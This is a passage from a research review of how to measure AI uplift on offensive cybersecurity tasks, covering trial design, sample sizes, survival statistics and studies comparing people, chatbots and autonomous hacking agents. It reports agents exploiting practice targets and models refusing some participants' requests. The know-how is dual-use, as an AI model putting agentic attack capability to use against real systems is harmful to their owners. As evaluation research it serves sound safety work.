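Two experts could both score 60% with the same model, one by making a single suggestion per task and the other by doing most of the work. Testers can distinguish these cases only if they log each expert's interventions. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, existing reporting standards give little guidance on recording how autonomous an AI was or how people changed its output.

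A useful log entry would include the time, the expert's exact words, what the agent was about to do, and the kind of intervention: a hint, a correction, a veto, a new lead, or a step the expert carried out. Approving an action doesn't change what the agent does, so it counts toward the expert's time but not as an intervention. Logging in this much detail is practical. Basque and colleagues captured 1,517 interactions with the model across 109 hours of work, along with participants' clicks and the labels they changed in the code. Tang and colleagues classified their chat messages by whether the person or the assistant was deciding the next step.

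Counting interventions isn't enough to score the expert's contribution, since ten reminders to continue may matter less than one good lead. To find out what an intervention contributed, testers could save the state of the agent and its target just before the expert steps in, then let several copies continue without help. If the expert corrected the hyphen in the lighthouse puzzle but eight of ten unaided copies also fixed it, the correction mostly saved time. This method works for sealed practice targets, which testers can copy, but not for a live network.

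Expert minutes should cover the time an expert spends reading, thinking and typing, separately from the time spent waiting for the agent. METR found that developers had trouble reporting their hours because they often did unrelated work while an agent ran. Separating the two can change a result greatly. Suppose an expert alone spends four hours on each task and solves 30%, but with an agent spends 20 minutes on each and solves 60%. The success rate doubles. If the expert can also steer other agents while one is running, four hours of active work now cover 12 tasks and produce about seven solutions instead of 0.3.

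Scoring by time to solve needs care because some tasks remain unsolved. If an expert stops at a four-hour limit, the tester knows only that a solution would have taken longer. Statisticians call this a censored observation. Leaving out censored observations can reverse the result. Suppose ten experts work alone and three succeed, after 1, 2 and 3 hours. Ten others work with a model and six succeed, after 1, 1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.5 hours. Among the successes, the average is 2.0 hours alone and 2.3 hours with the model, so the model seems to slow people down. If every failure counts as the full four hours, the averages are 3.4 hours alone and 3.0 hours with the model.

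When people stop at different times, testers can instead use the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate the share who haven't yet solved the task. At each success, they multiply the previous estimate by (1 − *d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of people working just before it and *d* is the number who succeed at that time. If one of ten experts succeeds after an hour, the estimate is 90%. Another expert's computer breaks in the second hour, leaving eight at work. When one of them succeeds, the estimate falls to 0.9 × 7/8, or about 79%. The method assumes that people who leave early would have done about as well as those who stay. That is plausible for someone whose computer breaks, but not for someone who gives up because they're stuck. Testers should count people who give up as still not having solved the task until the time limit.

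Some studies combine success and speed in one number. Basque and colleagues used an "understanding rate", a participant's score divided by the time taken. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) then used the same measure to compare autonomous agents with those participants on identical programs. This is a practical way to add *A* to a study that measured only *H* and *T*. But the ratio is the same for someone who scores 50 points in one hour and someone who scores 100 in two, and those results are not equal for an attacker who needs a complete solution.

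Measuring partial progress shows where the model's help had an effect. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* recorded which phases of an attack each participant completed and how long each phase took. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), participants wrote down their best guess at regular intervals, which can reveal when a model stops helping or starts to mislead them. Either record could show that a model gets people to the last phase faster without helping more of them complete it. A success rate would not show this.

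### How many experts a trial needs

The number of people a trial needs depends on how small a difference it has to detect. For two separate groups with success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number per group is approximately

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Setting *z*₁ to 1.96 gives a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and setting *z*₂ to 0.84 gives 80% power. If the model raises success from 30% to 48%, the first factor is 2.8², or 7.84. The bracket is 0.21 + 0.2496, or 0.4596, and the denominator is 0.18², or 0.0324. The result is about 111.2, so the trial needs 112 people per group, or 224 in total.

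Testers would need only 40 people per group to detect the rise from 30% to 60% in the table at the start of this section, but nearly 1,400 per group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. A joint rate five points below the agent's is almost as hard to detect. Even if testers ran the agent often enough to know its 40% rate exactly, they would need more than 700 people to distinguish it from a joint rate of 35%. No realistic expert trial is that large, so experts may have made the results somewhat worse even when a trial finds "no significant difference" between steered and autonomous runs.

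*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a stricter false-alarm risk of 0.5% for new claims. That raises the number of people needed in the example from 112 to 189 per group. The stricter rule would prevent some false alarms, but in expert trials it would mainly make it impossible to confirm any effect that isn't very large.

Existing studies fall well short of either number. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants in total. The ARTEMIS trial by Lin and colleagues had only ten professionals. Meta's study started with 141 volunteers of all skill levels, of whom 62 completed both stages. With 30 experts split into two groups, testers would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement only if the model raised the success rate from 30% to around 75%.

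METR (2026) reports that the biology trial with the supplied laptops, which had 153 novice participants, cost $1.9 million and that four people spent over a year on it. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle to such trials than cost, and expects teams of experts to be harder to recruit than novices.

The trial needs fewer people if each person attempts several tasks, although five attempts by one expert provide less information than one attempt each by five experts. If each person attempts *m* tasks and results from the same person have a correlation of *ρ*, the total number of attempts has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With five tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, so the trial needs 50 people per group instead of 112.

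### Differences between the people

With few participants, random assignment can easily produce unequal groups. If three of ten experts are far better than the rest, a random split into two groups of five puts all three in the same group one time in six. Testers can reduce this risk by sorting people by skill level and then randomising within each level. Job titles and self-reported experience are weak guides to skill, though Meta relied on self-reports, as did Basque and colleagues. A short practice task is a better guide. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), a crossover study of developers who repair software flaws with AI, used two training tasks for this purpose and excluded anyone who failed both. According to a calculation made beforehand, the study needed 60 participants to detect a medium-sized effect.

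Skill with AI tools matters separately from skill in security. In Tang and colleagues' competition, some participants who knew little about such puzzles but had plenty of practice with AI reached competitive scores, while others who knew more about the puzzles but had little practice with AI solved few challenges. A trial could therefore find no uplift among excellent security experts simply because they were using an agent for the first time.

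One remedy is to train participants, and the biology trial gave everyone four hours of training before assigning the groups. Even so, METR reports that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the models, although this might have helped them fix problems in their experiments. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) lists the opposite problem, that people can rely on a model too much, among the problems with uplift studies. Most of the people interviewed for that list thought participants should have AI training or experience if the purpose is to find the most a model could contribute. That seems right for a safety test, since a serious attacker would have months to practise. But the result then applies to trained users, so testers shouldn't present it as what a typical expert would gain today.

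An expert who already knows the answer can unintentionally ruin a comparison by vetoing wrong leads and steering the agent towards the solution. The pair is then credited with finding something the expert already knew. Basque and colleagues excluded all 13 specialists who had helped design their study from taking part. Zhang and colleagues went further and withheld most of the answers from the researchers who collected the data. Experts who steer should also not see records of the agent's autonomous runs on the same tasks, because those records show which leads fail.

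### Four groups on the same tasks

Testers can manage many of these problems by comparing four arrangements on the same unseen tasks: a person alone, an agent alone, a person with chat assistance, and a person steering the agent.

| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Chat assistance minus person alone | Uplift from the model's advice |
| Steering minus person alone | Uplift from a model that can also act |
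| Steering minus agent alone | Gain over the agent |
| Steering minus chat assistance | Effect of letting the model carry out the work |

Zhang and colleagues come closest to this in biology. They compared experts without AI, novices without AI, models alone, and novices with models. Novices with models were about four times as accurate as novices without them, but the models alone often beat the assisted novices. Uplift was large while the gain over the models alone was often negative, which is a more extreme version of the 35% case. No experts worked with the models, so the study can't show whether assisted experts would have done at least as well as the models alone.

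A cyber version could use fairly few experts if each one worked in all three human arrangements. Suppose 24 experts each attempt 12 new tasks, four in each arrangement, with the order and pairing rotated so that every task gets eight attempts per arrangement. The agent also attempts each task eight times. If the correlation among each expert's results is 0.3, and the model helps all experts about equally, this design has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly 16 points between two of the human arrangements. That is slightly better than the trial with 224 people who attempt one task each.

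Every group that uses a model needs the same model version, tools and token budget. The people who judge unclear results shouldn't know which group produced them. Experts also need to practice with both the chat assistant and the agent beforehand, or the comparison between steering and chat will partly measure which one they already knew how to use.

With 12 tasks and a four-hour limit on each, every expert would work for up to 48 hours. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for professional penetration testers, wages for 24 experts would total at most about $69,000. Paying the experts would probably be easier than finding 24 who are free for six days and writing 12 tasks that none of them has seen.

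## Does AI access make people better at attack tasks?

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Aguirre and colleagues, which AISI commissioned from the research institution RAND. It suggests chatbots from 2025 may have helped beginners with an easy attack, but almost nobody completed a hard one with or without them. The few studies that gave experts a model used older models or a narrower task, and found almost no benefit. In a large hacking competition, by contrast, AI users had a speed advantage that was biggest among the best teams, but those teams had chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

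### People below expert level

AISI wanted to know whether AI would help lower-skilled threat actors, so Aguirre and colleagues studied novices and "technical participants" who were below the level of expert offensive researchers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on three attack chains, sequences of linked steps that make up a whole attack. The tasks covered network operations, operating system exploitation, and finding and exploiting software flaws. Half of the participants had access to AI, and the models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

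According to RAND, the participants used these models as chatbots and had eight hours for the harder challenges. The trial can't show what expert steering adds because it tested chat assistance and none of the participants were experts.

On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues report that the differences in completion were generally not statistically significant, so chance differences between the groups could plausibly explain them.

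A trial of this size can settle little about how much AI helps novices. Suppose novices made up half of the participants, so that about 39 had AI and 39 didn't, and that AI raised their completion rate from 30% to 48%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, would run from about −3 to +39 percentage points. That result would be consistent with AI having no effect or more than doubling the completion rate.

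The failures on the harder chains are also only weak evidence that AI made no difference. If a task is far too hard for both groups, almost no one in either group will finish it, even if one group gets much further. The failures do suggest that a chatbot in 2025 wasn't usually enough to get a non-expert through a difficult attack. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that future studies concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little extra help could quickly lead to more successful attacks.

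AI access helped novices most on the first questions in the chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to carry on. "Execution" uplift would instead have improved their work throughout the chain. The difference matters for risk because onboarding brings in people who would otherwise have given up at the start, while better execution makes any attacker more successful. The researchers therefore recommend that AI developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers and that companies prepare for attackers who persist longer. However, the pattern may be a result of the test's design. If participants had to answer the questions in order, more novices would have reached the early ones, giving AI more chances to make a difference there.

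*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* tested one novice, a systems engineer with no hacking experience, who solved four of five challenges with an agent tool. This result fits the pattern but adds little evidence for it. At least 89% of the competitors in the comparison had solved three of those four challenges. On the challenge the novice failed, three of the four competitors used for comparison had also failed.

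Among people who completed a challenge in the RAND trial, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times as fast. These estimates weren't statistically significant either. They also leave out everyone who failed, which could hide some of the benefit.

The models also refused requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those people, or about a fifth of the AI group, lost time on three or more follow-ups. The trial is therefore a reasonable test of what someone could have got from a commercial chatbot in 2025, but an attacker with a model that never refused might have gained more. The results also shouldn't be applied to agents, because an agent solved all of the trial's challenges in a later RAND test.

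### What experts got out of a model

Meta's 2024 trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, included 31 offensive security experts as well as non-experts with technical backgrounds. It is now mostly of historical interest because of the model it used, Llama 3 405b. Participants had an hour to attack a practice machine with only web search, then another hour with the model. Meta counted how many phases of the attack each person finished. The phases were typically exploring the network, finding a weakness, exploiting it and gaining higher privileges.

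| | Phases completed with the model | Time saved per phase |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 22% more | 9 min 12 s |
| Experts | 6% fewer | 1 min 44 s |

Meta found no statistically significant difference for either group. The 22% increase is relative, so it isn't comparable with RAND's 18 percentage points. For example, it would raise an average of one completed phase to only 1.22. No non-expert completed every phase of either challenge, and the phases that the model may have sped up wouldn't have taken them much longer without it.

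The experts completed slightly fewer phases with the model, even though they'd already had an hour of practice. The model may have hindered them, but so may the conditions in the second hour. According to Meta, that hour may have overrun into people's scheduled meetings, adding time pressure. Some participants may also have hesitated to interrupt the model because they wanted to leave complete output for the observers. In one exchange that Meta published, an answer about printer vulnerabilities took 37 seconds to appear, so waiting for 20 answers like that would use up about 12 minutes of the hour.

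One experienced participant said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying specific exploits to try. Similarly, over 85 runs in Meta's separate autonomous test, Llama 3 could find services on a network and sometimes recognized vulnerabilities, but every attempt to exploit one failed. A copilot with this weakness mostly helps with the parts of an attack that an expert already finds easy. The result may therefore reflect the limits of Llama 3 more than a general inability of experts to benefit from AI.

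The study by Basque and colleagues has a better design, but it covers only reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use this skill to look for flaws, and defenders use it to understand malicious software. The two programs, which *Humans vs. Machines* describes in more detail, were a file manager that encrypted its files and a program that used its own communication protocol. Participants could earn up to seven points on each for showing they understood how it worked, and 39 of the 48 agreed that the tasks were representative of real software.

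With a model's help, novices' understanding rate rose by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts. The experts' rate barely changed. Because the rate combines points and time, the rise doesn't show whether novices understood more of the programs or just worked faster.

Basque and colleagues found that participants with a model assessed functions containing well-known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster. They also recovered at least 66% more of the names, comments and data types that disappear when a developer turns source code into a program. But this material was unhelpful more often than not, and it added noise to the analysis. Models also reported vulnerabilities that didn't exist, which harmed some experts' work. A plausible reason that novices and experts fared differently is that novices need to be told that a function is a standard cipher, while experts often recognize it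 anyway and then have to spend time checking the model's less reliable suggestions.

Unfamiliarity with AI probably doesn't explain the experts' result, because Basque and colleagues mainly recruited people who already used models for this work. But they recruited participants in 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a lot since then. Participants also couldn't run the programs to see what they did, which limited everyone.

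No published trial seems to have randomly assigned professional attackers access to a 2026 model. The ten professionals in the ARTEMIS trial by Lin and colleagues competed against AI agents rather than working with them, so the trial didn't measure whether AI access improves attackers' performance. The evidence on uplift for experienced attackers using current agents is mostly observational.

### The NeuroGrid competition

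Hack The Box, the training company whose platform hosted Meta's challenges, ran a 72-hour competition called NeuroGrid in November 2025. The competition had 36 challenges in nine areas of security, at four levels of difficulty. *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, the company's briefing for security executives, compares the 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one challenge.

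The AI-assisted teams connected models to the platform through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of giving models access to tools. The briefing says these teams worked with human oversight, but a Hack The Box press release says only that they were "often operating with human-in-the-loop". Some teams may therefore have steered their agents closely while others mostly left them alone. The challenges also included forensics and secure coding, which are not attack tasks.

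Hack The Box reports that the AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams. This ratio narrowed near the top of the rankings:

| Teams compared | AI-assisted solve rate relative to human-only |
|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 times |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times |

Hack The Box calculated these ratios by averaging the ratios for individual challenges, which can produce a larger figure than comparing average solve rates. Suppose that AI-assisted teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and human-only teams 20%, and that the rates on a harder challenge are 6% and 1%. The two ratios are 2 and 6, which average 4, but the average solve rates are 23% and 10.5%, a ratio of only 2.2. Hack The Box chose this method to stop popular challenges from dominating the result, but it can give a lot of weight to challenges that very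 few people solved.

Teams that solved nothing also account for much of the gap. Of the 958 human-only teams, 441 solved at least one challenge (46%), compared with 87 of the 120 AI-assisted teams (72.5%, although the briefing gives 73.3%). Among teams that solved at least one, the average solve rates were 27% with AI and 16% without, or about ten challenges and six. The advantage is then only 1.7 times. (IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) attributes the 27% and 16% to the "top" teams, but 16% would be very low for the top of a competition in which one human-only team solved everything.)

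AI may well have helped some teams get their first solution. But a human-only team could sign up, look at one challenge and leave, while a team that had gone to the trouble of connecting an agent was probably more committed. Hack The Box calls NeuroGrid the largest "controlled comparison" of its kind, and the groups did face the same challenges over the same 72 hours. But teams chose their group rather than being assigned at random, so the comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of commitment. The company also sells cybersecurity training, and its briefing recommends investing in training, which is a reason to be careful with its conclusions, though not to doubt the raw counts.

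The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. Hack The Box treats this as evidence that people still lead on the hardest problems. However, 958 of the 1,078 teams were human-only, so if the two groups had been equally good, the best team would still have been human-only about 89% of the time. Between them, the AI-assisted teams left three challenges unsolved. This is somewhat better evidence of a limit, but it could also reflect the smaller number of AI-assisted teams. If 1% of teams in each group could solve a particular challenge, there would be a 30% chance that none of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved it.

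Speed followed a different pattern from solve rates. The briefing says that among teams that solved a challenge, AI-assisted teams were 43% faster than human-only teams. They were 186% faster in the top 10% and 312% faster, or about 4.1 times as fast, in the top 5%. Hack The Box's *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, a web article about the briefing, reports that lower-performing AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower and often got stuck in unproductive loops. The overall figure is in some doubt because Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says AI-assisted teams were marginally slower on average.

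The elite figure also covers very few AI-assisted teams. If Hack The Box ranked each group separately, the top 5% is six of the 120 AI-assisted teams, compared with about 48 human-only teams. Six strong teams with well-built agents could produce a large speed advantage that other skilled teams wouldn't get from the same models.

### Agents among the strongest teams

Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, published in August 2026, looks at who used agents in a later competition for business security teams. Fifty-four teams had registered agent accounts, including 17 of the top 25 (68%) but only 16 of the 75 teams ranked 26th to 100th (21%). *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the people who brought agents as those who "least needed help".

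Hack The Box acknowledges that this association doesn't prove that agents caused the better results. The association also strengthens the main objection to the NeuroGrid ratios. If strong teams are more likely to use agents, comparing teams with and without agents will make the agents look more useful than they are. The two competitions had different entrants, so the same may not be true of NeuroGrid, but the choice to use AI was probably related to skill there too.

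Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. Only 46 of the 93 agent accounts were active, so the active ones were more productive than these figures suggest. People using other accounts may have found some of the remaining 95.8% of flags with a chatbot's help, which the account data wouldn't show.

In the report's three-year comparison, the median solution came 1,564 minutes into the 2024 competition, 978 minutes into the 2025 one and 827 minutes into the 2026 one. Hack The Box calls AI "a leading accelerator" of this trend, but notes that the challenges, the teams and their preparation also changed. About four-fifths of the drop had happened by 2025. The number of teams that solved every challenge mostly rose later, from two in 2024 to three in 2025 and 15 in 2026. If better AI caused both trends, it must have affected them at different times.

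### Do novices gain the most?

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that their larger estimates for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", where AI helps less skilled people more and so narrows the gap between them and more skilled people. Most of the available comparisons show the same pattern, but the speed results from NeuroGrid show the opposite.

| Study | Measure | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
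| Aguirre and colleagues | Completion of the easiest chain | +18 points | +5 points |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Speed among those who finished | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| *CYBERSECEVAL 3* | Phases completed | +22% | −6% |
| Basque and colleagues | Understanding per unit of time | +98% | Little change |
| NeuroGrid | Solve rate relative to human-only teams | 3.2 times (all teams) | 1.69 times (top 5%) |
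| NeuroGrid | Speed relative to human-only teams | 12.5% slower | 4.1 times as fast |

The RAND and Meta results are weaker evidence for skill-levelling than they look. Showing that novices gain more requires comparing two uplifts, and the uncertainty in both carries over into the comparison. Suppose again that RAND's participants were split evenly across the four combinations of skill tier and AI access, and that AI raised completion from 30% to 48% for novices and from 50% to 55% for technical participants. The two uplifts differ by 13 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for that difference would run from about −18 to +44. A trial would need nearly 1,800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference.

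The studies also define their skill groups differently. Meta's non-experts had technical backgrounds, so they may have been more like RAND's technical participants than its novices. Because RAND's more skilled participants weren't experts, its trial can support the claim that beginners gain more than technically capable people, but it didn't test whether beginners gain more than professional attackers.

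NeuroGrid doesn't measure skill separately from results. Hack The Box grouped teams by their final ranking, which depended partly on how well their AI worked, so beginners with an excellent agent could end up in the top 5% and experts whose agent kept looping could end up near the bottom. Teams whose AI worked well would also tend to be faster, which could produce some of the speed pattern even if AI were equally useful to beginners and experts.

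The ranking could also produce some of the narrowing in solve rates. If the best human-only teams solved 60% of the challenges, an AI-assisted team that solved all of them would have a solve rate only 1.67 times as high. A lower ratio among elite teams might therefore mean that they had less room to improve.

Ratios can make gains look larger when the starting rate is low. On NeuroGrid's Very Easy challenges, AI-assisted teams solved 42.6% and human-only teams solved 19.1%. On the Easy challenges, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The gap shrank from 23.5 to 14.2 points, but the ratio grew from 2.2 to 3.4. Hack The Box says AI's advantage peaked at 3.89 times on Medium challenges, but that doesn't mean AI added the most solutions there. The same problem affects comparisons between beginners and experts. If beginners improve from 5% to 23% and experts from 60% to 78%, both gain 18 points, but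 the beginners' rate is 4.6 times what it was and the experts' is 1.3 times.

AI can also make weaker teams look slower by helping more of them succeed, since their late solutions raise the median time. Hack The Box measured speed only among teams that solved a challenge, so these late solutions could explain part of the 12.5% slowdown it reported. The unproductive loops it describes could still be a problem.

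Another difference is that RAND's participants used chatbots, while NeuroGrid's AI-assisted teams used agents. A chatbot can explain an unfamiliar term or suggest the first command, which is particularly useful to a beginner. An agent can spend hours on a wrong approach if nobody notices, and an expert is more likely to notice. So chatbots might help novices most while agents speed up experts most. That would reconcile the two studies, but neither tested it, and the way Hack The Box ranked teams could instead explain much of the difference in results.

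The claim that novices gain most therefore seems fairly well supported for chat assistance on tasks that experts can already do. Basque and colleagues provide the best evidence, and the RAND and Meta estimates are consistent with it. The claim is much less certain for tasks that experts find difficult, because beginners may be unable to use a model's help at all, while an expert might need help with only one step.

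As agents improve, novices may also gain more than experts simply because they start from lower scores. If an agent solves 90% of a set of tasks alone, anyone who starts it and leaves it to work will score about 90%. A novice who could have solved 10% without the agent gains 80 points, while an expert who could have solved 70% gains 20. The expert can gain more than that only by solving some of the tasks the agent would have failed.

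## Does adding a person improve on the agent alone?

A person can help an agent solve tasks it would have failed alone, but can also make it fail tasks it would have solved. In a 2024 test, when agents still failed most tasks, a person's directions tripled one agent's score. In newer comparisons, agents working alone have outscored most human competitors, including people with AI help, though partly because the agents had better tools. These results are consistent with steering helping agents that often make mistakes and hindering those that rarely do.

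### Directions from a person

In *AutoPenBench*, Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 33 practice systems. Twenty-two were classroom-style exercises, and the other 11 contained publicly known flaws from real software. The agent solved seven (21%) alone and 21 (64%) with a person's help.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
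| Access control | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Web security | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Network security | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Cryptography | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Real software | 11 | 1 | 8 |

In the assisted runs, the person split each attack into smaller tasks and assigned them one at a time. The agent worked on each task by itself, reported what it had done and waited. The person could change the plan after reading the report. In a published example, most of the instructions are as general as telling the agent to keep exploring, but in one the person tells the agent that it has made a mistake and should correct it. Such leads and corrections amount to steering, although Gioacchini and colleagues describe the person only as a human user, not as an expert.

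Help made the biggest difference on real software. The unaided agent located the target machine in all 11 of those tasks but worked out what was running on it in only six, because it tended to accept a scanning tool's output instead of looking more closely. With help, it identified the flaw in all 11 tasks, exploited it in nine and finished eight. In cryptography, the agent usually recognized the weakness but couldn't carry out the attack, and directions helped little. They added one success, on a puzzle where the agent alone had recovered the key but left off the last two characters of the flag.

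The assisted setup added a person, but it also cleared the agent's working memory after each job, leaving only the report. Gioacchini and colleagues partly credit this clearing for the improvement, since long histories can distract a model. A program could do the clearing without a person. Repeated attempts might also have turned some failures into successes. When the researchers ran one of the failed tasks ten more times, the unaided agent succeeded in three or four runs (the paper's figures conflict). At that rate, it would succeed at least once in three tries 66% to 78% of the time. But neither clearing the memory nor repeating attempts seems likely to explain the rise from one success to eight on real software.

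### Help written in advance

Guidance had a much smaller effect in Zhang, Perry and colleagues' *Cybench* (2024), which tested eight models on 40 puzzles from professional-level competitions. The agent got only the final goal in one mode and a fixed series of questions leading up to the flag in the other. Nobody watched the agent or adapted the questions, so they were closer to graded hints than to steering.

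The questions gave away information even when the agent answered them wrongly. In one example, GPT-4o couldn't say which file contained the flaw, but the next question named the file, and the agent then got the flag.

Across all eight models, the agents succeeded in 31 of 320 attempts without the questions and 35 with them. Four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. GPT-4o went from five puzzles solved to seven, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model without the questions, went from seven to six. With only one attempt at each puzzle, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

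Zhang, Perry and colleagues then gave the two best models three attempts at each puzzle, using four versions of the agent software, and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. Guidance raised the score in six of the eight combinations of model and software and left it unchanged in the other two. No agent working without guidance solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes, but one agent with guidance solved a puzzle that had taken the fastest team just over two hours.

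However, counting the best of three attempts hides any attempts that the questions made worse. The guided agents also had more actions, with five per question, or 25 for a puzzle with five questions, compared with 15 in total for an unguided agent. Guidance also can't supply a missing skill. On the hardest puzzle, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out.

The experts' plan that Mamun and colleagues wrote for their agents was more detailed. It divided an easier attack into nine steps and a harder one into ten, with a test of whether each step had worked. In fully autonomous mode, the agents set their own tasks, so the totals in this table differ:

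| Model | Easier attack, alone | Easier attack, experts' plan | Harder attack, alone | Harder attack, experts' plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 of 20 | 9 of 9 | 10 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 of 20 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 3 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 of 11 | 3 of 9 | 3 of 11 | 4 of 10 |

These figures come from each model's best run, so they overstate what a typical run would achieve. The percentages can also mislead. Without the plan, Sonnet completed 16 of the 20 tasks in the easier attack in 199 minutes, but the four it missed included getting into the final target. With the plan, it completed the whole attack in 17 minutes and used about a tenth as many tokens.

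The plan didn't help every model. Gemini did no better with it on the easier attack, and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed only one of the nine steps. No model finished the harder attack, even with the plan. In the runs with the plan, models also received background facts about the network that the autonomous agents had to discover for themselves, so those facts may explain some of the improvement.

In one run in the mode where agents planned for themselves, Opus set out to get an administrator's credentials. It never got them, but it then reached the protected file by another route. A supervisor who had insisted on getting the credentials first might have prevented that success.

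### The competition where an agent came second

The evidence against adding a person comes from tests of stronger models. While human teams competed in the 24-hour university competition, Tang and colleagues ran four agents, each with three different Claude models, on the same 17 new challenges. The best of these 12 configurations solved 12 challenges and scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. It ran for about four hours and cost less than $100 in model access.

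Participants in the study had access to the agent's three models through a chat assistant, so a difference in models can't explain the agent's success. The agent could run commands directly and keep going, whereas a person using the assistant had to do the work between messages. The agent also had up to three attempts at each challenge, with a larger budget each time.

The result provides little evidence about experts, because only three of the 41 participants counted as experts in this kind of puzzle and 17 had never entered such a competition. The scoreboard is also an imperfect comparison with AI-assisted people, because fewer than half of the 95 competitors joined the study. Second place was the best of 12 results, and the weakest configuration scored only 300 points.

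The chat logs suggest that vague requests were part of the reason access to good models didn't help people more. Participants with a lot of AI experience succeeded in 62% of the tasks whose outcome was clear, compared with 27% for those with little. Participants typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after looking at them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the logs and thought these participants were acting as an interface between the model and the computer. The testers in the original PentestGPT experiment had much the same role, which adds delay but no judgement.

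The review also describes a team that did contribute on a difficult hardware challenge. It asked pointed questions informed by knowledge of the subject and solved the first part, which was further than any agent got. On a coding challenge, the same team added nothing to the original text and did no better than the agents. This is only one team on two challenges, but it fits the idea that what a person knows matters more than simply having someone involved.

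The same study has the best evidence that steering can still improve a strong agent. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the top-scoring agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, watching it and stepping in. They solved two more, raising the score to 5,700, which would have won the competition.

In one of the two, the agent had used up its budget trying to run a program that needed a graphical display in an environment without one. A person with reverse engineering experience told it to study the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested looking at more of the code. The agent did the rest of the work itself. Supplying the file fixed a problem with the test setup, while the other two interventions corrected the agent's approach.

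This improvement should be discounted somewhat. The developers knew their agent unusually well and could learn from its earlier failures. They also gave it another attempt, and nobody tested whether it would have solved either challenge on another attempt without help. Most importantly, they returned only to challenges it had failed, so the test could not show whether their help would ever turn a success into a failure.

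### Rerunning the RAND challenges

RAND reported in June 2026 that Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved each challenge from the trial by Aguirre and colleagues in under an hour, including the harder ones that nearly all the participants had failed to solve. The total cost was less than $20.

At least three things changed between the two tests: the models were newer, they could act instead of only giving advice, and nobody without security knowledge was choosing the next step. The results therefore don't show that the people were the problem. To separate the effects of these changes, testers would have to run the 2025 models as agents and give the newer models to people, both as chatbots and as agents. The comparison by Tang and colleagues is better controlled because the models stayed the same, but the tools and the person still changed together.

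RAND mentions that people provided some minimal oversight of the agents to work around processes that had hung. This takes no knowledge of hacking, but without it a run might never have finished. RAND also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. At least one run therefore had an easier start than the human participants did.

Even with these qualifications, the results suggest that the original participants could have added little to the newer agents' solve rate, since a person can't improve the solve rate of an agent that already solves everything. They might have sped the agents up or interrupted them.

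### When a rescue is possible

Agents often fail in ways that a person watching would notice. SC Media describes a test in which an agent made about 500 tool calls over an hour without finding a way in. A human analyst searched more thoroughly and got full access in about five minutes, through a management page that still had its default login. The researchers concluded that human direction combined with AI execution works best. That is plausible, but this example only compares an agent with a person and doesn't test the two working together.

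Agents can also stall after a fast start. Anthropic reports that at an invitation-only competition in June 2025, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour and climbed to fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th. Anyone watching could have seen that it had stalled, but helping it make progress again would have taken more skill.

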